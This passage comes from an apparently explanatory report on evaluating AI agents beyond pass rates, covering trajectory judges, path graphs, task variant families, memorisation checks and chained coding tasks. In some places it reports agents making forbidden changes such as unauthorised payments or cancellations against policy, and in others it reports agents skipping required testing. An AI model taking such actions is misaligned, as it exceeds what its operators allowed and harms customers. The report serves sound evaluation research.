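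The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The gate also gives every violation the same weight. Mistral's most common fault in the airline tasks was misreporting data, such as getting a refund calculation wrong, and this disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment does.

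*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs from τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark, and also found many violations. At least one policy violation occurred in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. These counts include failed runs. The new labels agreed with a human baseline on 27 of 30 runs.

A much cruder rule can still be useful. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared only whether each customer-service task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. Two people labelled 120 of the runs and identified 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. The rule caught all 11, but it caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which people thought the agent had decided wrongly about changing data. In most of the runs it missed, a change was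 called for, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

### Graphs of the trajectory

Someone has to write rules, whereas a graph can show patterns across thousands of runs, including ones nobody thought to look for.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) converts a coding agent's trajectory into a graph called Graphectory. Each distinct action is a point, and arrows show the order of the actions. If the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to an earlier point and forms a loop, which a program can count. Other arrows connect folders to the files inside them and show whether the agent searched the project steadily or jumped around.

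Fixed rules also label the actions as localization (L), patching (P) or validation (V), so that a run shrinks to a short string. Two runs on one Django task show what this reveals:

- The model Devstral produced L₅P₅LPV. It took five steps to find the code and made five edits, two of which repeated an edit that had failed. Then it looked again, made another edit and ran a test.
- DeepSeek-V3 produced L₆P. It took six steps to find the code, edited it once and submitted the patch without testing it.

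Both runs passed with nearly identical patches. The scaffold's instructions are to locate the bug, fix it and test the fix, so DeepSeek-V3's run counts as a plan violation. It would rank above Devstral's run on a score that rewards short runs, but below it on one that rewards testing.

Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs by two scaffolds, each used with four models. Failed runs generally had larger graphs and more loops than successful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, however, most of the measures did not separate successes from failures, because the model explored widely and tested repeatedly even when it succeeded. The researchers also read a sample of the runs to check the patterns their program had flagged as inefficient. They confirmed several kinds of waste in the search and editing phases, but none of the patterns flagged in the testing phase was a real inefficiency.

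The graphs can also trigger warnings while the agent works. Liu and colleagues tried this on 86 tasks where every earlier attempt had shown problems in the agent's trajectory. The warnings removed the problems in about 94% of cases and raised the resolution rate by 11.9% on average, so at least some of the flagged behaviour was worth correcting.

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, use graphs to decide whether each run passes. They merge 2 to 10 passing runs into a graph and look for states that every recorded path to success goes through, which compiler engineers call dominators. For example, when an agent opens the editor VS Code and searches for some text, the main window appears in every run, so it is essential, while a loading screen appears in only some runs, so it is optional. A new run passes if it contains the essential states in order and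 ends in the right place, whatever else it contains.

In a test with 3 example runs and 25 new ones, the method judged all 25 correctly. It was much worse at explaining failures, recognising 8 of 11 faults in the software but only 1 of 3 mistakes by the agent. Sharma and colleagues report that the agent's own account of whether it had succeeded was right 82.2% of the time, but they list only two wrong accounts among the 25 runs, which would make the figure 92%. All the runs came from one artificial set-up in which an extension was either installed or missing, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the method would do on harder cases.

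A few example runs can easily make an optional step look essential. In the VS Code example, the Start menu counts as essential, so an agent that opens the program from a desktop icon would fail. If 30% of good runs skip a step, the chance that all three examples include it is 0.7³, or 34%. With ten examples, the chance falls to 3%.

### Models that read the trajectory

A language model can judge a run without a list of rules or a set of examples. It receives the user's request and some or all of the trajectory, and returns a verdict or a list of errors.

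*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed using an agent as the judge, since an agent can look up evidence for itself. The test used 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving the trained model in a particular folder. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the agent judge agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, compared with 60–70% for an ordinary model judge. The agent judge cost about $31, while the human evaluation cost about $1,298.

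*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) notes that on Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, grading separate checkpoints agreed with human judgments more closely than grading the whole trajectory at once. The checkpoints probably helped because they were small, concrete requirements. Anthropic similarly suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown".

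More recent results for overall verdicts are much less encouraging. Im gave several judges the full record of each of the 120 labelled runs, with and without the company's policy. The table compares some of these judges with Im's simple rule and the benchmark's own check of the final database.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
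| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Check of the final database | 0 | 9 |

The policy made the stronger judge reject most of the good runs. Without the policy, the judge's verdicts matched the human labels for task correctness in an estimated 74% of runs, compared with 77% for the simple rule and 82% for the database check.

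A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In the main experiment of 2,160 runs, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the database check in only 56.2%. The two human raters also had difficulty. They initially agreed about whether the task was done correctly in 84% of runs, but about whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65%. Their agreement about policy rose to 74% after they clarified the criterion.

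A judge's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into correct runs and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. The judge flagged 45% of the faults that left the outcome intact, but it also flagged about 40% of the correct runs, a difference of only 4.8 percentage points. Four types of fault didn't change the reply, so the judge saw the same text as it did for the correct runs, but it still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults.

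Finding the faulty step is harder than giving a verdict. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 trajectories. In one, the agent said it would call a search assistant, but its code only printed the request. A model acting as judge had to name each error's type and the step where it occurred. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Models have improved a great deal since May 2025, so this figure is a poor guide to current judges' ability.

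Long trajectories cause another problem if the judge sees only part of them. Im also tested a model that had to approve each database change before the agent made it. To save space, the software cut off every message after 800 characters. In one run, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the model couldn't confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times.

### Grading the outcome or the path

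Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee, and requiring a fixed sequence penalises those approaches. For instance, a test that expects the agent to search for a function before editing it will fail an agent that read the file's name in the error message and went straight to that file. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

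But Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund requires the agent to call an identity check. The two positions are compatible, because searching first is only one way to find the code, while the identity check protects customers from fraud. Evaluators disagree about which steps to require and how to allow for unexpected routes. Some, such as Sharma and colleagues, compare a run with several successful ones. Others write rules only for what an agent must never do.

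| Method | Faults it can miss | Good runs it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | A correct refund without an identity check | A valid result that differs from the expected one |
| One fixed sequence | The right tools with the wrong amounts | Any other valid route |
| Several reference runs | A fault that all the references share | A valid route that no reference took |
| Prohibitions only | Aimless work, and harm that nobody thought to forbid | A legitimate exception to a rule |

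The number of corrupt successes may make outcome grading look weaker than it is. In Im's data, checking the final database caught all 11 forbidden changes, because each left the database in the wrong state. Rules about the path add most when a violation leaves the final database correct. An agent might read another customer's records, give false information about a fee or, in an example that *CXBench* (2026) takes from τ-bench, process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Rules are also useful for deployed agents, since nobody has prepared a correct final database for a real customer's request.

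Prohibitions should be paired with an outcome check, because an agent that does nothing violates none of them. For most purposes, it is probably best to combine an outcome check with a short list of prohibitions and required safeguards. Measuring how closely a run resembles earlier ones is more useful for diagnosing problems than for deciding whether the run passes.

### What a path score shows after an upgrade

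Cao and colleagues' results show that a path score can change whether a new model looks like an improvement. If a company replaced Kimi with Mistral in its retail agent, the pass rate would rise from 61% to 68%, but the share of runs that passed without a violation would fall from 27% to 16%.

A path score can also reveal a regression when the pass rate doesn't change. The following numbers are invented and describe two versions of a coding agent that must never touch a customer's live data.

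| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Passed without breaking a rule | 76% | 66% |
| Passing runs in which the agent tested its final patch | 90% | 65% |
| Average steps on tasks that both versions passed | 18 | 27 |

The second row shows a regression if the rule is sound and the check is accurate. The check records a yes or a no for each run, so the evaluator can test the drop for significance the same way as a change in the pass rate. The fall in testing is a warning, but it matters less if the company tests every patch anyway. The extra steps could mean that the new version gets lost more often, or that it reads more of the code before making a change. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), a tool for comparing how sets of runs move between phases, can help an evaluator tell which.

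Graphectory's measures would have made some better agents look worse. Runs with Claude Sonnet 4 had more complex graphs than runs with weaker models, so a company that switched to it might conclude that its agent had become less efficient. Sonnet 4 also often went from reading code to running tests without an edit in between. It was often reviewing its patch and deciding what to test, but the method counts this pattern as a shortcut.

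Average path length can rise just because an agent solves harder tasks. Suppose the old version passes 60 easy tasks in 10 steps each. The new version passes the same tasks in 10 steps each and also passes 20 hard tasks in 40 steps each. Its passing runs now average 17.5 steps, although it is no slower on the easy tasks. The last row of the table avoids this problem because it includes only tasks that both versions passed.

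Reference runs can also favour the old version of an agent. If they all come from a version that opens a file before editing it, a new version that makes the same edit with a single command will seem to have skipped a step. The evaluator can have a person check a few of the new version's successful runs, add them to the references, and rescore both versions against the expanded set.

If a model does the scoring, its instructions must also stay the same, because adding the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol reject most of the good runs. If the path score changes but the pass rate doesn't, the surest way to find out whether the agent got worse or just works differently is to read a sample of trajectories from both versions.

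## Scoring groups of variants of one task

An agent's trajectory can look careful even if the agent passed only because it had seen the fix in training or because the task's wording happened to suit it. An evaluator can check for this by changing the task in ways that should make no difference and seeing whether the agent still passes. These versions of the task form a variant family.

The idea is older than AI agents. *CheckList* (2020) tested language software by changing inputs in ways that should not affect its answers, and *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers can be changed.

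### Building a family

Evaluators can vary at least five parts of a task:

- Wording: "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan".
- Names and numbers: a file, a function, a date or an amount changes.
- Irrelevant material: the request mentions the weather, or unrelated text comes before it.
- Tools: a tool times out on the first call, or returns the same data with the fields in another order.
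- Starting state: the document that the agent has to edit is closed, or a dialog box covers the window.

The starting states come from *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), in which a language model proposes variants and a validator rejects any that change the task's goal. A new name or number often changes the right answer. If the original task asks for a meeting on 5 January and the variant asks for one on 9 March, the evaluator also has to change the date the grader expects.

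The variants in a large family may differ very little. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) examines LIBERO-Object, a robotics benchmark with 50 standard starting states for each of its ten tasks. In six of the tasks, the object the robot must handle is in the same place in all 50 states.

### Checking that the variants are equivalent

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) grades each run by the final state of the data. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and it passes if the cheaper of two flights is confirmed in his name. But this check doesn't test whether a variant still asks for the same thing. If a rewording left out "cheapest", an agent that booked the more expensive flight would still fail.

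Evaluators therefore have to check the rewordings. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in the casual style of real requests to coding agents. They compared a language model's judgements with those of two people on a sample, then had the model audit all 403 candidate families, and discarded 22.

Their results also show why a variant must keep all the information in the original. Casual wording alone had no significant effect in any of eight comparisons. But when they removed the description of how the software should behave, the share of bugs that agents fixed fell by 8 percentage points. A request without that description is a harder task, so it does not belong in the same group.

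Tool faults need a similar check to confirm that the agent can still finish the task. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates episodes in which the usual path stays open despite random failures from those in which every path is blocked. In a blocked episode, the agent should hand the problem to a person, so scoring by task completion would penalise the right response. Even a recoverable fault makes the task somewhat harder, because the agent has to notice it and try again.

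### Four scores for a family

The following invented results compare two versions of a customer-service agent. Each version ran once on each original task and once on each of its five variants.

| Task | Old version: original | Old version: variants passed | New version: original | New version: variants passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | pass | 5 of 5 | pass | 5 of 5 |
| Change an address | pass | 5 of 5 | pass | 3 of 5 |
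| Refund in euros | pass | 4 of 5 | pass | 1 of 5 |
| Rebook a flight | fail | 0 of 5 | fail | 1 of 5 |

Both versions pass 75% of the originals, and no task is a negative flip. The variants can be scored in four ways:

- The mean over variants is the share of all variant runs that pass. It falls from 70% to 50%.
- The share of families passed in full counts a task only if all five variants pass. It falls from 50% to 25%.
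- The drop is the pass rate on the originals minus the mean over variants. It grows from 5 points to 25.
- The worst-variant score takes the lowest pass rate in each family and averages these over families. With one run per variant, it equals the share of families passed in full.

The mean score across variants is the best estimate of how the agent will do if users' requests vary in the same way as the variants. The share of groups in which the agent passes every variant matters more to a company that needs every customer to get the same treatment. This share resembles pass^k, except that the runs differ in wording or circumstances. The worst-variant score adds information only when each variant is run several times. Repeated runs can show, for example, that an agent fails mainly when the customer writes dates with the day first.

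A large drop can have several causes. The new version passed the original refund task but only one of its variants, so that pass may have been luck. If the agent passes the original only twice in ten more runs, the first pass was probably luck. If it passes all ten, it depends on something specific to the original, such as a memorised answer or a familiar phrase.

Chance also affects these scores. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each variant, so the changes have no effect on it. With one run per variant, it will pass all five variants in only about 59% of families. With ten runs per variant, the lowest of the five pass rates will average about 78%. The evaluator therefore needs to run the original task as many times as all the variants combined and calculate the same score from those runs for comparison.

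The drop in score from original tasks to their variants is also harder to interpret if some tasks have no variants. In *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each kind of change could be applied to only 30% to 57% of the problems in CRUXEval, a set of code-reasoning problems. Problems containing text that could be altered were harder than the rest even in their original form. Comparing their variants with the whole benchmark would have exaggerated the drop, so the paper also reports scores on only the original problems used to make each set of variants.

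### Meaningless text before a question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how models respond to irrelevant text. They generated random strings of three to eight lowercase letters, removed those that occur often in English, and combined the rest into ten meaningless texts of 10,000 tokens each. They put each text in a separate message before the question. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts.

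These are question-answering tests, not agent tasks. They use up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, and the open-ended Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA.

Let sᵢ₀ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly without added text, and sᵢⱼ the chance with text j. With M texts, the change for that question is

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢ_M) / M − sᵢ₀.

For N questions,

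mean change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N,

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N,

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ).

Suppose the changes for five questions are +40, −40, 0, 0 and 0 points. The mean change is 0, because the gain cancels the loss. Instability is the mean of the changes without their signs, so it is (40 + 40)/5, or 16 points. Worst-tail degradation is calculated from the worst tenth of the questions, which rounds up to one question here, so it is 40 points.

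Both measures would usually be above zero even if the added text had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 points on average. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues imitated the whole experiment using only the answers given without added text. They drew one group of these answers at random to serve as the baseline and ten more to stand for the ten texts, then calculated both measures. Any difference between these groups is due to chance. They repeated this many times and subtracted the average from the observed value:

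corrected instability = observed instability − average instability in the imitations.

They corrected the worst-tail degradation in the same way. The table shows some of the corrected results, with all changes in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Correct without added text | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
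| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's mean score changed by at most 0.9 points on each of the four benchmarks, and its worst-tail loss was at most 12.2 points. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3.0 points overall on GPQA but 53.2 on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Gemini's average improved by 8.5 points, but its score on the worst-affected tenth fell by 21.5.

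The correction can subtract too much. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly really fell by 40 points, noise makes some estimates of the fall too high and others too low, so it adds almost nothing on average, but the correction still subtracts it. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the mean change is −2.1 points but the corrected instability is 1.2. Uncorrected instability can never be smaller than the size of the mean change, so the correction probably subtracted too much here.

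Instability can also miss some effects because Δᵢ is an average. If five of the texts help with a question and the other five hurt by the same amount, Δᵢ is zero. A worst-variant score would be more sensitive to such effects, but two answers per text are too few to estimate it.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were on average uncorrelated with those in another, and the 10% most degraded questions overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a list of fragile questions compiled with a different model. A model's uncertainty without the added text modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but hardly predicted whether it would rise or fall.

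Most of these models answered without reasoning first, and the others used their lowest reasoning setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. An agent that reasons before each action may therefore be steadier than the models in the table, though it has many more steps at which something can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave the effect over many steps to future work, but they found similar instability with random web pages and with earlier conversation about other questions, which are closer to what an agent reads.

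An upgrade can raise a model's average accuracy while making irrelevant text more damaging on some questions. On the older MMLU benchmark, gemma-4-12B answered 58.5% of questions correctly before it was tuned to follow instructions and 78.5% afterwards. But its worst-tail degradation, which measures how much irrelevant text hurts performance on the worst-affected questions, rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

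### Rewording and tool faults in agent tasks

The broadest test of this kind on agents is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. They gave each task five rewordings. In separate tests, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the names and formats that the tools used. For each kind of change,

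robustness = the smaller of 1 and (pass rate with the change / pass rate without it).

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most models scored near the maximum when tools failed or changed format, but their scores varied widely when only the wording changed. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising, because a failed tool seems more serious than a change in wording.

However, the formula compares two averages, so gains and losses can cancel. In the five-question example above, robustness would be a perfect 1.

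Gupta tested rewording and tool faults together on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% on a version with paraphrases, distractions and corrections partway through the request. These figures match 155 and 141 passes out of 160 runs. But the test had only 20 tasks, each run eight times per level of rewording, so failures on two tasks could account for nearly the whole decline. A correction partway through may also make a task harder, and half of the runs included tool faults.

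Gupta reports that the most harmful fault was a limit on how often an agent may call a tool. The pass rate was 93.75% with these limits and 98.75% with timeouts. With 80 runs each, the difference is four runs (Fisher's test, p = 0.21).

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects from unreliable tools. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 normally, 0.72 when the user's messages were confusing and 0.61 when the tools were unreliable. All 24 models in the study lost more points on this benchmark from unreliable tools than from confusing messages.

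The choice of faults probably explains much of the difference from Rabanser and colleagues' results. An agent can often recover from a timeout by retrying. The tools in AgentNoiseBench could also return wrong or misleading data, and Wang and colleagues tuned the disturbances to lower the performance of a strong model, o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Their scores are therefore closer to stress-test results than to estimates of ordinary performance.

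Evidence on rewording is also mixed. Kim and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on coding agents, perhaps because their rewritten issues kept every error message, file path and piece of code. Customer-service requests contain fewer details that must stay the same when reworded. Kim and colleagues also compared average pass rates, so improvements on some issues could have cancelled out declines on others.

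A variant may be more realistic than the original wording of a task. Kim and colleagues examined 718 real requests and found that 88% stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. When they gave agents requests with the same mix of information as the real ones, pass rates fell by 6.4 points on average, and MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second. Because these short requests leave out information, they measure how well agents handle requests from real users rather than whether agents memorised the benchmark.

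### Renamed and rewritten code

SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, so agents may recognise them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a tool called SchrodingerRepo that disguises a task in four ways:

1. It rewrites the issue in other words.
2. It renames files, modules, classes and functions throughout the project. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.
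3. It changes the order of functions and classes within files.
4. It rewrites the code around the bug without changing what the code does.

For the renaming, a translator between the agent and the real project shows the agent the new names and converts its commands back. After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers check that SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests still pass and its fail-to-pass tests still fail. People also reviewed 100 examples of each kind of change.

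| Model | Original tasks | All four changes | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |

Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its larger drop is not directly comparable. For the other three models, new names lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Rewriting the issue lowered scores by at most 2.0 points.

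The variants also change which of two models scores higher. Replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4-mini would raise the pass rate by 2.2 points on the original tasks but lower it by 0.6 points on the disguised ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Agents spent most of their extra effort navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, although it submitted the same patch in both. In the original, it searched for a familiar method name and found the right file at once.

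One objection is that the new names are less informative. Someone who has never used Django can guess that a `QuerySet` has to do with database queries, but `LedgerSuite` gives no such hint. The disguise could then make a project harder to understand even for an agent that had memorised nothing.

To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On the older tasks it had lost about 24% of its passes. The same loss here would be four or five passes, which chance could hide. The number of actions is better evidence, because it rose by only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones. Familiarity therefore probably explains much of the drop, but a test with one model and 19 passes can't show how much.

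A more direct check is to test whether the drop is largest for the code a model knows best. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) does this, using the probability a model assigns to the original code as a sign of familiarity.

Changing the starting state can affect success rates far more than changing names. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept each task's request and hidden tests but started the agent from code that another agent had submitted as finished and that failed those tests. On tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the success rates of five models fell by 20.6 to 53.5 points, and some models changed places in the ranking.

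These starting states contain hidden mistakes, so they are not equivalent to the originals, but much of the work is already done. The typical inherited project passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, even though the same model could pass most of them when it started from clean code. The agents tended to accept the inherited work instead of comparing it with the request. The drop therefore measures a separate skill, which a company needs if its agents take over unfinished work from people or from each other.

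### Five variants are not five tasks

Variants of one task, like repeated runs, tend to agree in their results, so an evaluator can't count them as separate tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes: a group counts as a single observation if its results always agree, and each result counts in full if they are unrelated.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey research for the cases in between:

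design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of variants per family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Suppose a benchmark has 100 families of five variants and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the 500 results carry as much information about the average as 167 independent ones. The correct error bars are √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as those for 500 separate tasks. Using 50 variants per family instead of five would take ten times as many runs but add only about 18% more information.

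A simple solution is to average the results within each family and treat the family as the unit, as Li and colleagues do when a task has several starting states. The bootstrap then works as it does for repeated runs, but draws whole families instead of tasks. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this sampling automatically.

Small benchmarks remain a problem even with this method. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard formulas, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using those formulas with fewer than a few hundred questions. Gupta used 20 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used 26 from τ-bench, so small differences between agents in those results may well be due to chance.

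### When a faulty variant looks like a regression

Suppose a task asks an agent to cancel both of a customer's flights, and a careless rewording says "cancel the flight". The grader still requires two cancellations. The old version of the agent cancels both and passes, while the new version asks the customer which flight she means and fails. The result looks like a regression, although the new version responded more sensibly to the request it received.

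Faulty variants lower the strictest score the most. If every family has five variants and 5% of all variants are faulty, spread at random, about 23% of families will contain at least one faulty variant. A perfect agent would then score 95% on the mean over variants but only 77% on families passed in full.

Variants also have the same mistakes as the original task. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in them. Rewording one of these tasks five times would have produced five variants with the same mistake.

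The evaluator should give both versions of the agent exactly the same variants and read the ones that only the new version fails. The evaluator should also read any variant that almost every agent fails even though the same agents pass the rest of its family. If a variant is faulty, the evaluator must remove it from both versions' scores.

Testing every task this way is expensive. Zhang and colleagues' design needs 40 answers per question, so 500 coding tasks would take 20,000 runs. At the $0.42 per run that Huang recorded for GPT-5, that would cost about $8,400 for each version. Testing only its 50 most important tasks would cost a company about $840 per version. The company would learn little about the overall pass rate, but it could find out whether a customer's wording determines if a refund goes through.

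## Scoring chains of changes to the same code

SWE-Residual showed that agents tend to accept faulty code that another agent left behind. In everyday use, the faulty code is often their own. Suppose an agent adds gift cards to a shop's checkout and accidentally breaks refunds, which no test covers. A month later, somebody asks it to add partial refunds, and it builds them on the broken code. A benchmark of separate tasks can't reproduce this, because it restores a clean copy of the project before each task. Tests of existing behaviour may catch the damage, but any damage they miss is discarded with the old copy.

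### How a chained evaluation works

A chained evaluation gives the agent a series of requests and keeps its code from one request to the next. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, made 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each chain works as follows:

1. The evaluators take 20 consecutive changes from a project's history, each with tests by the project's developers. A language model turns the tests into a written request, and the agent never sees them.
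2. The agent receives the first request and the project as it stood before the first change. It edits the code, runs any tests it likes and submits.
3. A grader runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, along with the project's existing tests.
4. The agent doesn't learn the result. The next request starts a new conversation, with the code exactly as the agent left it.
5. After request 20, the chain is complete if the code passes every test still in force.

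By the end of a chain, 24.5% of the tests from earlier requests checked behaviour that the human developers had since replaced. The grader drops these tests because keeping them would penalise an agent for doing what the later requests asked.

Ten agents completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In about 40% of attempts, the agent passed every request on the first try and never broke a passing test.

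### The arithmetic of twenty steps

If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all of them follows the same formula as pass^k. At 95% per step, the chance of passing twenty in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 90% chance of passing all twenty, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

Chains magnify small regressions between versions of an agent. A fall in the pass rate from 97% to 95% per step is hard to detect on separate tasks, but it lowers the chance of passing every step in a 20-step chain from 54% to 36%.

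An agent may score low on long chains because each step is another chance to fail, and not because it is especially weak at long work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the actual score with the one predicted from short steps. An agent that makes 80% of repairs correctly should complete four in a row about 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, something besides its error rate on single repairs is lowering the score.

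Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% of chains that agents complete with the 95% of requests they complete one at a time. But if each request independently had a 95% chance of success, agents would finish only 36% of chains without a failure, slightly below the actual 40%. The contrast alone is therefore not evidence that early mistakes harm later work.

Real steps are not independent, partly because some chains are harder than others. If an agent passes 99% of steps in half of the chains and 91% in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it passes all twenty steps in 48% of chains. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 46 of the 280 chains, and no agent completed another 44. If the agents had failed independently of one another, both groups would probably have been empty.

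Mistakes can also make later steps harder. Suppose an agent passes 97% of steps on sound code and 80% on code with an earlier mistake, and never repairs its mistakes. It would pass all twenty steps in 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of chains, because every step in those chains starts from sound code. Its average pass rate over twenty steps would be 93%, and using that average in the formula would give only 23%. The formula needs the pass rate on steps where all earlier steps passed.

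### What an unnoticed mistake does to the next request

To measure the harm from mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of the code. One contained the agent's own unnoticed mistake, and the other was the human developers' code from the same point in the project. They counted only failures of that request's own tests.

| Model | Failures after its own mistake | Failures on the developers' code |
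|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference is clear for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, but chance could explain it for Fable 5. When the agents' earlier work had passed all its tests, their success on the next request was within 4 points of their success on human-written code, so agent-written code is not the problem in itself.

Agents seldom repaired their mistakes later. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%).

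In another experiment, agents that failed a request were told only that verification had failed, and they had one chance to repair the code. This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. It also increased the share of chains with a code regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, because some repairs broke other things.

### Agents that break their own earlier work

Cuadron and Gupta examined the first failure in each chain, since everything before it had passed. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, labelled the causes of 1,645 first failures. Code regressions were the most common cause for every agent, at 37% to 55%. Across first and later failures, the model identified 1,251 regressions in which a previously passing test failed. In 1,111 of these, the agent had broken hidden tests from its own earlier requests.

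These labels are rough, because GPT-5.6-sol was also one of the ten agents and two models chose the same label for only 55% of failures in an earlier check. In the grader's more reliable records, 44.4% of first failures broke at least one older test, and the other 55.6% failed only the tests for the new request. Regressions are the largest class because the labels divide the rest into several types, such as missed requirements and wrong logic.

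One example comes from Cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators (markers placed above a function) that each worked alone. Request 9 was to make them work together on one function. GPT-5.6-sol searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve and concluded that there was none, because the decorators were only one commit old. Its redesign passed the new test but broke two of request 8's tests, which kept failing for the rest of the chain.

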